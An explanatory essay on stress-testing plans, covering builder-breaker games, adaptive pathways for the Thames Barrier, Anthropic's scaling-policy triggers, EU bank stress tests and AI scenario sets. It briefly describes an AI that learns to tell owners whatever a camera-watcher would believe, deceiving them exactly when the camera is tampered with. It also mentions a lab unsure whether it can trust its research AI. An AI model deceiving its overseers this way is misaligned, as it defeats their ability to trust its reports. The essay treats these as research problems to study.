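The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems safe, tested methods in repeated rounds in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" tells a story in which it fails. The builder then changes or replaces the method, and the breaker tries again. One person can play both parts. The story doesn't have to be likely, but it has to be plausible and specific enough for the builder to see what went wrong.

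The report's main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The owners watch the vault through a camera, but a thief could tamper with the camera, and the AI might know about it when the owners don't. The builder proposes training the AI to answer questions about the vault, using cases in which people are sure of the right answer. The breaker replies that the AI might learn to give whatever answer a person watching the camera would believe. Its answers would match an honest AI's in every training case and differ only when somebody fooled the camera, which is when the owners most need an honest answer. The builder's plan assumes that an AI that answers correctly in easy cases will also be honest in hard ones.

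The researchers went through many more rounds without finding a method they couldn't break. That was useful in research, where they could discard an idea in an afternoon without building anything.

The same procedure works on the agreement:

1. The builder proposes inspecting declared data centres. The breaker says that B builds a secret one.
2. The builder adds satellites that look for sites using unusual amounts of power. The breaker says that B spreads the work over a hundred ordinary sites.
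3. The builder proposes registering every advanced chip at the factory. The breaker says that B opens a secret factory.

By the third round, the plan depends on chip factories being too large and too few to hide. That is a much more specific claim than "inspectors would notice a breach", and A's intelligence service can investigate it. But someone has to decide when to stop, because a breaker can always invent another story, and an agreement that would fail in some conceivable case may still be far better than none. A can use the test of vulnerability to set aside any story that couldn't plausibly happen within ten years.

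### Plans that change course

Once planners know how an assumption might fail, they can make the plan adaptive. Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2019), in *Supporting DMDU*, distinguish this from reviewing and revising a plan every five years. In an adaptive plan, the timing of a change depends on events, so nobody knows it beforehand.

Assumption-Based Planning produces a main plan and a set of prepared responses. Planners use a response when its *trigger* occurs, such as a chip stock reaching a certain size. An alternative, Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, replaces the main plan with a series of actions, and planners move to the next action when the current one is no longer good enough.

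An action reaches its *adaptation tipping point* when it stops meeting the plan's objectives. A sea wall, for example, might be good enough until the sea has risen by 60 centimetres. Planners work out the tipping point of each possible action and which actions could follow it, then draw the results as a map much like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, and the stations show where planners can change lines. A route across the map is a pathway. Planners use the map to avoid cheap first steps that lead to a dead end, and to see which options they have to protect now, perhaps by keeping land free for a larger wall.

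The tipping point is a condition, so its date depends on the scenario. Suppose that replacing the sea wall takes 30 years of planning and building. If the sea rises by 6 millimetres a year, it will reach the tipping point of 60 centimetres in 100 years. The planners can wait 70 years before they commit to a replacement, when the rise is 42 centimetres. At 15 millimetres a year, the wall lasts 40 years, and they have to commit after ten years, when the rise is 15 centimetres. If they had set the trigger at 42 centimetres, they would act 18 years too late. A trigger therefore has to come well before the tipping point, and it may need to account for how fast conditions are changing as well as how much they have changed.

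The best-known plan of this type is Thames Estuary 2100, which England's Environment Agency drew up to protect London and the estuary from tidal flooding until the end of the century. Its planners mapped possible routes before Haasnoot and colleagues set out the pathways method under its present name in 2013. The plan assumes the sea will rise about 90 centimetres by 2100, but the planners also checked what they would do if it rose by as much as 2.7 metres.

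In the early part of the plan, the agency mostly maintains and modestly improves the existing system, including the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river. Later, it will raise the walls and banks along the river. Towards the end of the century, it will need either a much-improved barrier or a new one. The agency didn't have to choose between them when the plan began in 2012, so it could avoid paying early for a barrier that might turn out to be unnecessary or too small.

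The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flow and the condition of the defences, and carries out regular reviews. In 2023 it published an update that brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier by 15 years, to 2050. It also set 2040 as the date for choosing the late-century option, which should be ready by 2070. The agency has therefore revised the plan at least once before a disaster forced it to, though London hasn't yet had to make the expensive choice of a late-century option.

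The plan also shows how easy it is to misread a signpost. The agency wants to close the barrier no more than about 50 times a year, because it needs time for maintenance and frequent use makes a breakdown more likely. In the winter of 2013–14 it closed the barrier 50 times, but 41 of those closures were to relieve river flooding after exceptional rain. Somebody who looked only at the total might have concluded that the sea was rising much faster than expected and started planning a new barrier.

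### When acting on a trigger is costly

Starting a sea wall early costs money, but it doesn't put London behind a competitor. The states in the AI agreement are in a harder position because whichever acts on a trigger may lose ground to the other. Analysts can test the timing of triggers in a simulation, as they have for the Colorado River, but there the prepared action always takes place. Real decision-makers can change the rule when they see what acting on the trigger would involve.

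In a recent case, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. This voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models set levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a "binary trigger".

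On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped that commitment. The new version has public safety goals with target dates instead, along with regular reports that estimate the risks from Anthropic's models. It also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

The company's main argument was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said that the industry hadn't reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

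Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the change closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some of them also called AI companies' safety commitments in general worthless. In a second article on the details, he argues that the old commitment gave Anthropic a reason to stay able to pause, and he worries that without it the company won't be prepared to stop even if it wants to. He also objects that a model no longer has to pass any check before release.

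In Assumption-Based Planning terms, a load-bearing assumption of the original policy was that other developers would accept similar limits or governments would impose them. When that assumption failed, changing the plan was reasonable. Anthropic's argument about a lone pause may well be right, but the company could have made it in 2023 and written down then what it would do if competitors didn't follow. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company that made it, so a company that drops the promise on those grounds gives outsiders little reason to rely on its next one.

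It was also getting harder to tell whether the trigger had been met. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like, as Anthropic (2026) records in the policy's history. When a threshold depends on judgement, the company that would face the consequences of crossing it is badly placed to decide whether it has.

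None of the three updates that Anthropic had listed by July 2026 restored the commitment. Version 3.1, in April, made clear that the company can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. It also clarified that the threshold of AI doubling the rate of progress meant AI capabilities advancing twice as fast, not researchers becoming twice as productive. Version 3.2 gave more power over external reviews to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the company's seven directors. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

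Anthropic has also moved its safety goals. It postponed the first phase of two ambitious security projects from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on more general security improvements first. It later reported that it had broadly achieved the goals. The change may have been sensible, but it shows that Anthropic can change the goals it sets for itself.

Later in 2026, Anthropic did accept a significant delay. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved more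 than 100 additional employees to safety work, and that Amodei described six weeks as substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

The delay counts against the prediction that Anthropic would do nothing to interfere with its business plans. It is weaker evidence that the company would act on a trigger, because Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and the company chose both its timing and its length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Eleven days earlier, at the company's stock market debut, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth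 period for the AI startup*, 2026). Outsiders have no way to check whether the company has reached that point.

The listing may also make the next delay harder. In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts told NPR that commercial pressure could affect decisions such as whether to hold back a risky model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could resist that pressure, but all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said founders and employees could ally against the trust in, for example, a dispute over whether to spend a couple of months on extra tests.

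One way to make a trigger hold is to have someone outside the company enforce it. Amodei's proposals for legislation would let regulators block a model's release, or even its internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. Every company covered by the law would face the same rule, which would also weaken the argument that a company pausing alone helps reckless competitors, although the law wouldn't bind developers in other countries.

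States can't easily hand such a decision to a regulator, but they can arrange for the response to happen unless somebody stops it. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a participant could complain that Iran had seriously broken its commitments. United Nations sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member couldn't use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning, because the veto could only block the vote to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025. The sanctions formally returned in September, but Russia and China called the move invalid and refused to accept the result.

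A and B could likewise lower their limit on computing power automatically when the agreed test shows that dangerous systems need less of it. They would first have to make sure that the test measures only one thing. If London had responded automatically to the Thames Barrier's 50 closures, for example, it would have committed to a new barrier because of a wet winter.

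## Which scenarios should a plan be tested against?

People can work through only a few scenarios by hand, so the result of a stress test depends heavily on which ones they choose. If every scenario is mild, a weak plan will pass. If every scenario shares a feature, such as hostility between the great powers, the testers won't learn how the plan performs without it.

### Building a set

A common method is to choose two uncertainties, take two extreme outcomes for each, and combine them into four worlds. For the agreement between rival states A and B to limit computing power, planners might ask whether the power needed for a dangerous AI system falls quickly or slowly, and whether a third country can build such a system. Four worlds are easy to remember and discuss, but the planners learn nothing about the uncertainties they left out, such as whether B cheats. If they choose the two uncertainties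 poorly, the four worlds are uninformative, as Wack found with his first scenarios at Shell's French company.

Each added uncertainty multiplies the number of combinations, so there are soon too many to examine individually. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law in which Hua and Belfield used five factors with 486 combinations. It also describes a study in which Kilian and colleagues used 14 factors with 15,116,544 combinations, which would take nearly 29 years to read at one minute each.

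Hua and Belfield examined most of the factors separately, which hides how they interact. For example, a government might prefer advanced AI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, and prefer AI that is easy to control. But if AI is easy to control, an early arrival could be better because people would benefit sooner. Kilian and colleagues instead surveyed experts and used a computer to find four scenarios that represented clusters of their forecasts. This method accounts for interactions, but it misses any future that no expert expects.

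Planners can also shrink the set of scenarios by ruling out combinations of outcomes that make no sense, a technique called *morphological analysis*. Checking pairs of outcomes takes much less work than checking whole scenarios. Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 combinations of answers but only 144 pairs of answers, and ruling out a single pair removes 128 combinations.

Other writers skip the combinations and tell one story in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) follows a single timeline of AI development. Unlike a grid of end states, a story like this can show how one event leads to the next, but it tests a plan against only one future.

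### Two sets for AI policy

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) combines these methods. Its team consulted more than 70 experts, listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five broad ones. Combining two extremes of each gave 32 possible scenarios. The team removed the implausible and incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five scenarios. The team then wrote a story for each and scored it from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on the five broad uncertainties.

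| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Capability | Open access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Very capable open-source models cause accidents and help criminals | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies automate jobs with capable but narrow systems, and the public objects | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many groups, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
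| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | The economy depends on systems that may be too general to test fully | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | AI improves more slowly than people expected | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The scenarios are "policy off", meaning they include no new interventions by the British government. Officials can therefore add a policy to each scenario and ask what it changes. If a scenario already included a licensing law, they couldn't use it to find out whether licensing helps. GO-Science admits that it is implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030.

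The team also left out any largely favourable scenario, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action. Officials therefore can't use the set to check whether a policy would do needless harm in a world where capable AI was going well. AI Disappoints comes closest, but AI in that scenario is so limited that a badly designed law would prevent few benefits.

Global cooperation scores no higher than 3 in any of the five scenarios. GO-Science recommends stronger international collaboration as a low-regret measure, partly because problems in the scenarios are harder to manage when governments act separately. That may be right, but planners can't use these scenarios to study how close cooperation might go wrong, for instance if governments all adopted the same bad rule.

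The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. It kept nine, dropping those it saw mainly as causes or effects of the others, such as a global economic crisis or widespread job losses. It turned the nine into yes-or-no questions and considered every combination of answers. Some combinations were contradictory. For example, if the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, neither can be a year ahead of everybody else.

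The team dropped other combinations for more debatable reasons. It ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, but two governments could start a race because they expected automated research, even if it never arrived. It also left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought futures with misuse were more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the set small, though it didn't consider the omitted futures unlikely. A ban on open models will therefore look better against this set than it should, because no scenario shows the full benefits lost by banning powerful models that would have done little harm.

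Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts. The team had assumed, for example, that an arms race would end in open conflict, but after their comments it added an ending in which the rivals stay hostile without fighting. The published set has five scenarios, each with two endings. To help readers navigate them, the Centre for Future Generations sorts the scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete, though those two axes alone would have given only four scenarios.

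In the scenario called Plateau, AI progress is slowing by 2027, and the leading company bets on one last, enormous training run. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, investors pull out, and cheap open models become useful in everyday life. In the other, it succeeds, and a rival soon releases an open model almost as good. By December 2027, a research group has broken the open model's safeguards, and hackers use uncensored copies to attack companies and local governments. Leaving open models unregulated looks sensible in the first ending but reckless in the second. The endings don't diverge until mid-2027, so a government has to choose a policy that is tolerable in both or prepare to change course when it sees how the training run turns out.

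### Wind-tunnelling

*Wind-tunnelling* means testing each plan against every scenario, as engineers test different wings in the same wind tunnel. Planners draw a table with plans in the rows and scenarios in the columns, and write a judgement and the reason for it in each cell. GO-Science recommends this kind of exercise, which it calls "stress-testing". Officials doing it also ask how a policy would have to adapt to work in each scenario.

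Suppose a government wants to prevent large-scale AI accidents and misuse. It is considering two plans and tests them against the four GO-Science scenarios that are most relevant to that goal.

| Plan | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| License the largest developers | Weak: anyone can copy and alter an open model | Weak: there are too many developers, some in hostile states | Mixed: a few companies are easy to supervise, but inspectors can't test everything their systems can do | Mixed: there is little danger to prevent, and licences cost money |
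| Strengthen the cyber defences of hospitals, councils and small firms | Mixed: this limits attacks but not accidents | Good: many attackers have only moderately capable tools | Weak: the risky systems are already inside the organisations | Good: ordinary cybercrime continues |

Neither plan does well in the first column. Licensing fails there because the licence binds the developer, who has no control over an open model after releasing it. The government could therefore also require data centres to check which customers are running advanced models. GO-Science similarly concludes from its scenarios that laws on powerful open-source AI may have to cover users as well as the original creators.

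The planners then rescore the whole row. The change raises the first cell only from weak to mixed, since some people will still run models on their own machines. It does little in the Wild West, where less capable systems need less hardware, and it makes the last cell worse, because data centres would be checking customers who pose hardly any danger. So the planners add a trigger that starts the checks only when an openly available model reaches an agreed score on a test of dangerous abilities. The Knife's Edge column still has no good cell, so it needs a different remedy, such as keeping essential services able to run without AI.

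The number of good cells a plan gets depends on how many scenarios of each kind are in the set, so counting them is not a reliable way to choose a plan. Half the scenarios here assume open access, which puts licensing at a disadvantage. A government that expected a few companies to stay in control would have reason to give those scenarios less weight. The reasons in the cells are more useful than the scores, because a colleague who disagrees can see exactly what to dispute.

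### When the scenarios are too mild

A set of scenarios can include the right kinds of trouble but make them too mild to expose weaknesses. European bank supervisors had this problem twice in little more than a year.

In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) tested whether 91 banks would still have enough capital, which absorbs losses, after two bad years. To pass, a bank needed capital worth at least 6 percent of its assets, weighted by risk. Seven banks fell short, by a combined €3.5 billion, according to CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010). Allied Irish Banks (AIB) and Bank of Ireland passed, and Ireland's financial regulator said the banks had faced "a severe stress level", according to The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB pass European stress tests*.

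On 28 November 2010 Ireland announced a preliminary agreement on an €85 billion rescue (IMF, 2010). This included up to €35 billion for the banks, €10 billion of it immediately (Irish Government, 2010).

The recession in the test was mild. In the adverse scenario, the European Union's economy did not grow in 2010 and shrank by 0.4 percent in 2011, whereas it had actually shrunk by 4.2 percent in 2009. CEBS considered the scenario "severe enough", partly because its growth figures were well below the available forecasts. But the distance from a forecast shows only how surprising a scenario would be. To judge whether it is severe enough, the testers have to compare it with conditions that would make the banks fail.

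The supervisors also left out some of the most important dangers, including any default by a government. They marked down government bonds that banks held for sale (in the trading book), by 12.8 percent for Irish bonds, but not those held for the long term (in the banking book). According to AIB's *CEBS Stress Test* (2010), all of the bank's €4.1 billion exposure to the Irish state was in its banking book. The same markdown there would have cost AIB €529 million before tax, and it had passed with only €352 million to spare.

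The gap is larger in AIB's figures. It started with €8.5 billion of capital. In the adverse scenario, it earned €0.9 billion before loan losses and lost €9.8 billion, which should have left it about €0.4 billion below zero. Yet the published result shows final capital of €5.3 billion. Tax and accounting adjustments may explain some of the difference, but the supervisors also counted fundraising that banks had announced but not completed. The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut* says AIB passed on the basis that it would raise €7.4 billion. The Irish government was underwriting the sale of new shares, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Press Releases July-December 2010* (2010). AIB's pass therefore depended on help from a state that would soon need rescuing itself. This is the opposite of a policy-off test, because the supervisors included the remedy in the scenario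 before checking how bad the problem was.

The supervisors also did not directly test whether banks could run out of cash. Even a bank with plenty of capital can run out if its lenders all want their money at once. *The Financial Measures Programme Report* (Central Bank of Ireland, 2011) describes how large depositors and bondholders in Ireland increasingly took their money out when it fell due, even though the government had guaranteed it.

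That report set out the results of a much tougher test, after which four Irish banks had to raise €24 billion, including €13.3 billion for AIB. The two tests used different definitions of capital, and the second included losses from selling assets, so the totals aren't strictly comparable. The second test was tougher mainly because house prices fell by more than 17 percent two years running in its adverse scenario, and because an outside firm used detailed loan data to estimate the losses. The Irish economy shrank by only 1.6 percent in the first year of that scenario and then grew slowly, so the size of the recession was a poor guide to how severe the scenario was.

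CEBS's successor, the European Banking Authority, corrected some of these faults in July 2011. According to its summary, quoted by beSpacific, it required banks to set aside more against government bonds in their banking books and made borrowing more expensive in the scenario. It also published each bank's result with and without the capital committed in early 2011. The European Banking Authority's *Results of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test under the adverse scenario* (2011) shows that AIB's ratio was 10 percent with that capital and −2.8 percent without it.

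Even so, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed that test with a ratio of 10.4 percent, more than twice the new pass mark of 5 percent, and was close to collapse less than 12 weeks later. The scenario still included no government default, as City AM's *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* points out. The supervisors also assumed a "static balance sheet", according to the National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update*. This meant that a bank's loans and borrowing stayed much as they were in December 2010. The test allowed for borrowing to become more expensive, but not for lenders withdrawing their funding.

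The European Commission defended the test by saying that the market for government debt had worsened since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). This is a poor defence, because a stress test is meant to show what happens when conditions get worse. The adverse scenario was supposed to cover two years, but events overtook it within three months. The Authority's chairman, Andrea Enria, was more candid, telling a committee of the European Parliament that the tests had failed to reassure markets, especially because of how they treated government debt.

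### Starting from failure

In a *reverse stress test*, the testers assume the plan has failed and work out what would cause that. They don't have to decide in advance how severe a scenario should be, because they calculate how bad conditions must get before the plan fails and then judge whether such conditions are plausible.

For AIB in July 2010, one kind of failure would have been falling below the 6 percent mark. Ignoring tax, its surplus of €352 million would have disappeared if its losses on loans and similar assets had been about 3.4 percent larger than in the test, if its Irish government debt had lost 8.5 percent of its value, or if it had raised €352 million less than planned. None of these required a catastrophe, and the supervisors marked down Irish bonds by 12.8 percent elsewhere in the same test.

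The testers would then look for one event that could cause several of these losses together. If investors lost confidence in the Irish state, its bonds would lose value, and its promise to underwrite AIB's new shares and its guarantee to depositors would be worth less. AIB could then run short of capital and cash at the same time.

The method also works for the agreement between A and B, which would fail within its ten-year term if the computing power needed for a dangerous system halved more often than about once every three years. The negotiators need to find out whether progress could plausibly be faster than that, and no longer have to argue about which rate to put in their scenarios. A's researchers can look for evidence on that question.

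Reverse stress-testing resembles a premortem, but in a premortem people usually list causes of failure without working out how large each would have to be. As in the builder and breaker's game, somebody has to judge which failures are plausible. The testers can also define failure too narrowly. A team that looked only at AIB's capital ratio might never have asked about its cash. When many causes interact, a computer can search for the combinations that lead to failure.

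### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The Centre for Future Generations chose not to assign probabilities to its scenarios because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and think about the decisions that lead to it. Convergence Analysis argues that planners eventually have to judge which scenarios are likelier. Ideally a strategy would work in every scenario, but most will work in some and fail in others.

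There are good reasons to distrust probability estimates. Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which the forecasting site Metaculus did only slightly better than chance. In a later tournament, AI experts and forecasters with strong track records debated the risk of human extinction for months, and their estimates still didn't converge. A policymaker who gets a single probability may never learn how much the forecasters disagreed.

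Many scenarios also can't be given a useful probability. A scenario with enough detail is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. GO-Science says that its five scenarios may overlap and that the real future will probably contain elements of all of them, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100 percent.

But scenarios without stated probabilities still depend on judgements about likelihood. Both teams threw out combinations they found implausible, which amounts to giving them a probability close to zero. Readers will also supply their own probabilities, perhaps by treating every scenario as equally likely or ignoring the ones they dislike.

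A planner can often settle this by working out the break-even probability, as with a crucial consideration. Suppose the checks on data centres lower the plan's value by 2 in every future and prevent a loss of 40 in futures with dangerous open models. The checks are worth having if the probability of such futures is above 5 percent. Two advisers who put it at 10 percent and 60 percent can agree to go ahead. If the checks lowered the plan's value by 12, the break-even point would be 30 percent, and their disagreement would affect the decision.

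The advisers would then need a question precise enough to forecast. Convergence Analysis recommends using scenarios to find such questions, and the Centre for Future Generations has already defined its nine factors precisely enough that several could be used. One is whether anybody has publicly released a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations. Forecasters can give that a probability and later check it against what happened, which they can't do with the scenario "AI Wild West".

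## What does writing a plan out year by year reveal?

Each cell of a wind-tunnelling table contains a verdict and a reason, but not the steps by which the plan would succeed or fail. To check those steps, planners can write out year by year how the plan would succeed, a method called scenario scrutiny. The AI Futures Project described the method in 2025, and in July 2026 it published the largest example so far, an account of how the United States and China might delay superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way) until 2040.

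### Two questions

The writer starts from the present, puts the plan into effect and keeps asking "what happens next?" At each step, the writer also asks whether the world is in *equilibrium*, meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. If an actor could do better by changing course, the writer has to let it do so or state explicitly why it doesn't. There may well be a reason, since real people miss opportunities through ignorance or poor coordination.

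Writing out the agreement between A and B year by year reveals another way it could fail. In the first year, both declare their data centres and the inspectors arrive. But A's largest AI company wants to train a system above the limit, and a country that hasn't signed the agreement would welcome the investment, so in the second year the company starts building there. The planners had pictured a third country acquiring chips only for itself. They now have an earlier signpost to watch, which is what A's own companies are building abroad.

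The AI Futures Project compares this level of detail to that of an invasion plan. A general might say which army group will land on which beach, which city it will take by what date, and where it will dig in against the expected counterattack. Colleagues can find fault with that plan much more easily than with a proposal to land everyone and head for the capital.

One reader objected that the equilibrium question doesn't work when leaders act on ego or whim. If China's president insulted the American president on television, the reader argued, American policy might change a great deal even though the national interest hadn't. A writer can allow for this by treating the leader, rather than the country, as the actor, but then has to guess what that leader wants.

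### Six weaknesses

The group lists six weaknesses that a story can expose. One is that a proposal has almost no content, and the group calls such proposals *applause lights*. Suppose someone calls for the democratic, multinational development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work a person can. To write even the first year, they have to decide which countries take part, how they vote and who runs the computers. They may discover that they had no idea beyond approving of democracy, and can then start working out a real proposal.

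Other proposals rely on a bad analogy. Retraining displaced workers makes sense if automation creates new jobs for them, as earlier waves did, but AI might be able to do the new jobs too. If AI does all office work, displaced workers have to move into manual jobs or jobs where customers want a human. The writer then has to ask whether there are enough of those jobs, and how long automated researchers would take to build robots that can do the manual ones.

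People also pursue goals without asking what would follow from reaching them. Many AI strategies amount to beating China in a race to AGI. The essayist Gwern, whom the group quotes, asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead over China. It could sabotage Chinese AI projects, threaten air strikes, license the technology to China or simply enjoy a year of rapid growth. The year after that would look very different depending on the choice, so nobody can judge whether winning is worthwhile until they have made it. In Bostrom's terms, winning the race is a subgoal, and its supporters haven't checked whether it would help or harm their larger goals.

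A plan may also depend on optimistic assumptions, especially that somebody will ignore their own incentives. For example, countries that sign an AI safety agreement would otherwise be racing each other, so they will probably look for ways out of it. Readers can find other such assumptions by interrupting the story with "what if" questions, much like the breaker in the Alignment Research Center's game. They could ask what happens if the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator, or if AI takes longer to develop than expected and China has time to build its own chip industry.

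The group found an inconsistency in its draft story, in which the United States and China agreed to a pause before either had an AI that could program better than any human. A robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking that both sides were keeping to it, and much of that technology didn't exist. The group therefore added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" to an earlier part of the story, named after the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccine development.

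Finally, a proposal may miss the important part of the problem. The group's example is a law that makes AI developers liable for the harm their systems cause. It tests the law in the *AI 2027* scenario, where the fictional American company OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 to do AI research 50 times faster, without knowing whether it can trust the system. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. If OpenBrain continues, it may lose control of Agent-4, and if it stops, it gives up its lead. The liability law may have prevented some risky product releases in earlier years, but it doesn't help OpenBrain with this choice.

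The group accepts two replies from supporters of liability. Supporters may be more worried about criminals misusing AI, in which case the courts will still be working after the harm is done. Both sides can then see that they disagree about which future is more likely. Supporters may also regard liability as one useful measure among many. To test such a measure, the group suggests writing out the future you expect, adding the policy and checking whether anything changes. If nothing does, you look for a future in which the policy would matter and ask how much you had to change the future you expected to get there.

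The liability example also shows that how important a law looks depends on the scenario the writer chooses. A lead of two months leaves no time for a lawsuit, so the liability law was bound to look irrelevant. If AI instead improved slowly and harmed a few people at a time, the same law might be the most important one.

### What a plausible story proves

If nobody can write a plausible story in which a plan solves the hard problems, the group treats that as a serious warning sign. But a plausible story doesn't show that the plan is good. The group compares it to the blueprint, costs and structural calculations in a builder's bid. A client would be foolish to hire a builder who couldn't supply these, but supplying them isn't enough to justify hiring the builder.

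A plan can be plausible at every step and still be very unlikely to work. If it needs 20 things to go right, and each has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones have gone right, the plan has a 12 percent chance of working. A reader who checked the steps one at a time would probably accept all of them.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writing a plan as a story has drawbacks. Readers can get stuck on details because they can't tell which parts the writer is confident about or which parts matter to the plan. It is hard, for example, to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability" and then continue the plot. Notes and supplements help. A story also takes much longer to read than a set of principles, so a busy official needs a short list of the main ideas as well.

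The other two drawbacks affect the writers' judgement. Filling in so much detail may make them more confident while they remain confused about the parts they skipped, though outside reviewers can catch some of this. They may also fixate on the one future they have described, since people tend to judge an event as more likely when they find it easy to imagine. The group considers this perhaps the biggest risk, and its answer is to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and turning points. This is slow, as the team spent most of a year on its next scenario.

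### A story about delaying superintelligence

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026, describes Plan A. Its six authors recommend the plan's policies and predict their effects, but they don't predict that governments will adopt the plan. They think AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years, and that an unregulated race would end in human extinction or in a tiny group holding irreversible power.

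The fullest short account is Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text. In the scenario, a series of alarming AI developments in the late 2020s convinces the American government that it has lost control of events. Its analysts warn that if America slows down alone, China will overtake it, so the president proposes joint regulation, and China agrees. The authors think China would accept because it has similar fears about AI and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

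| Period | What happens in the story |
| --- | --- |
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence |
| Early 2030s | Companies train more capable systems, below a ceiling that both governments raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Both governments hold the ceiling at about the level of the most gifted humans, and use these systems to work out how to make AI trustworthy |
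| 2040 | Governments give AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The two countries also make AI research public, which lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Despite the delay, the economy grows very fast. The American government pays every citizen $25,000 in 2033 and, adjusted for falling prices, $1.6 million in 2035.

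Alexander gives several reasons why the plan doesn't include a longer delay. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and by his count the 2015 agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. China might also hide about 1.5 percent of its chips, and the authors calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive military advantage with them. Better chips and methods will gradually make dangerous systems easier to build in secret. And while people wait, they remain exposed to other dangers that safe AI might reduce, such as engineered pandemics.

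These reasons fit together well, which suggests that writing the story was useful. Each has a rough timescale, and the story needed a pace that fitted all of them. The conflict between principles such as "slow down" and "verify compliance" would probably have gone unnoticed in a list.

The verification programme is the clearest case of the story changing the plan. The authors say it changed their current policy priorities as well as the plot. Alexander thinks the technology would take one or two years to get ready. If it takes two, work has to start by 2027 for an agreement in 2029 to be possible. A planner could have found the same gap by listing the assumptions behind the agreement, but a dated story also shows when the work has to begin.

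### The odds behind the story

A success story gives a misleading impression of how likely success is, so readers also need its authors' probability estimates. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo gives 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it". Kokotajlo also puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if the plan goes ahead.

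According to Friedman, the authors' analysis gives the agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Multiplying the remaining 52 percent by the authors' 3 to 15 percent chance that governments adopt the plan gives a chance of about 2 to 8 percent that it is both adopted and largely intact until about 2040, as happens in the story.

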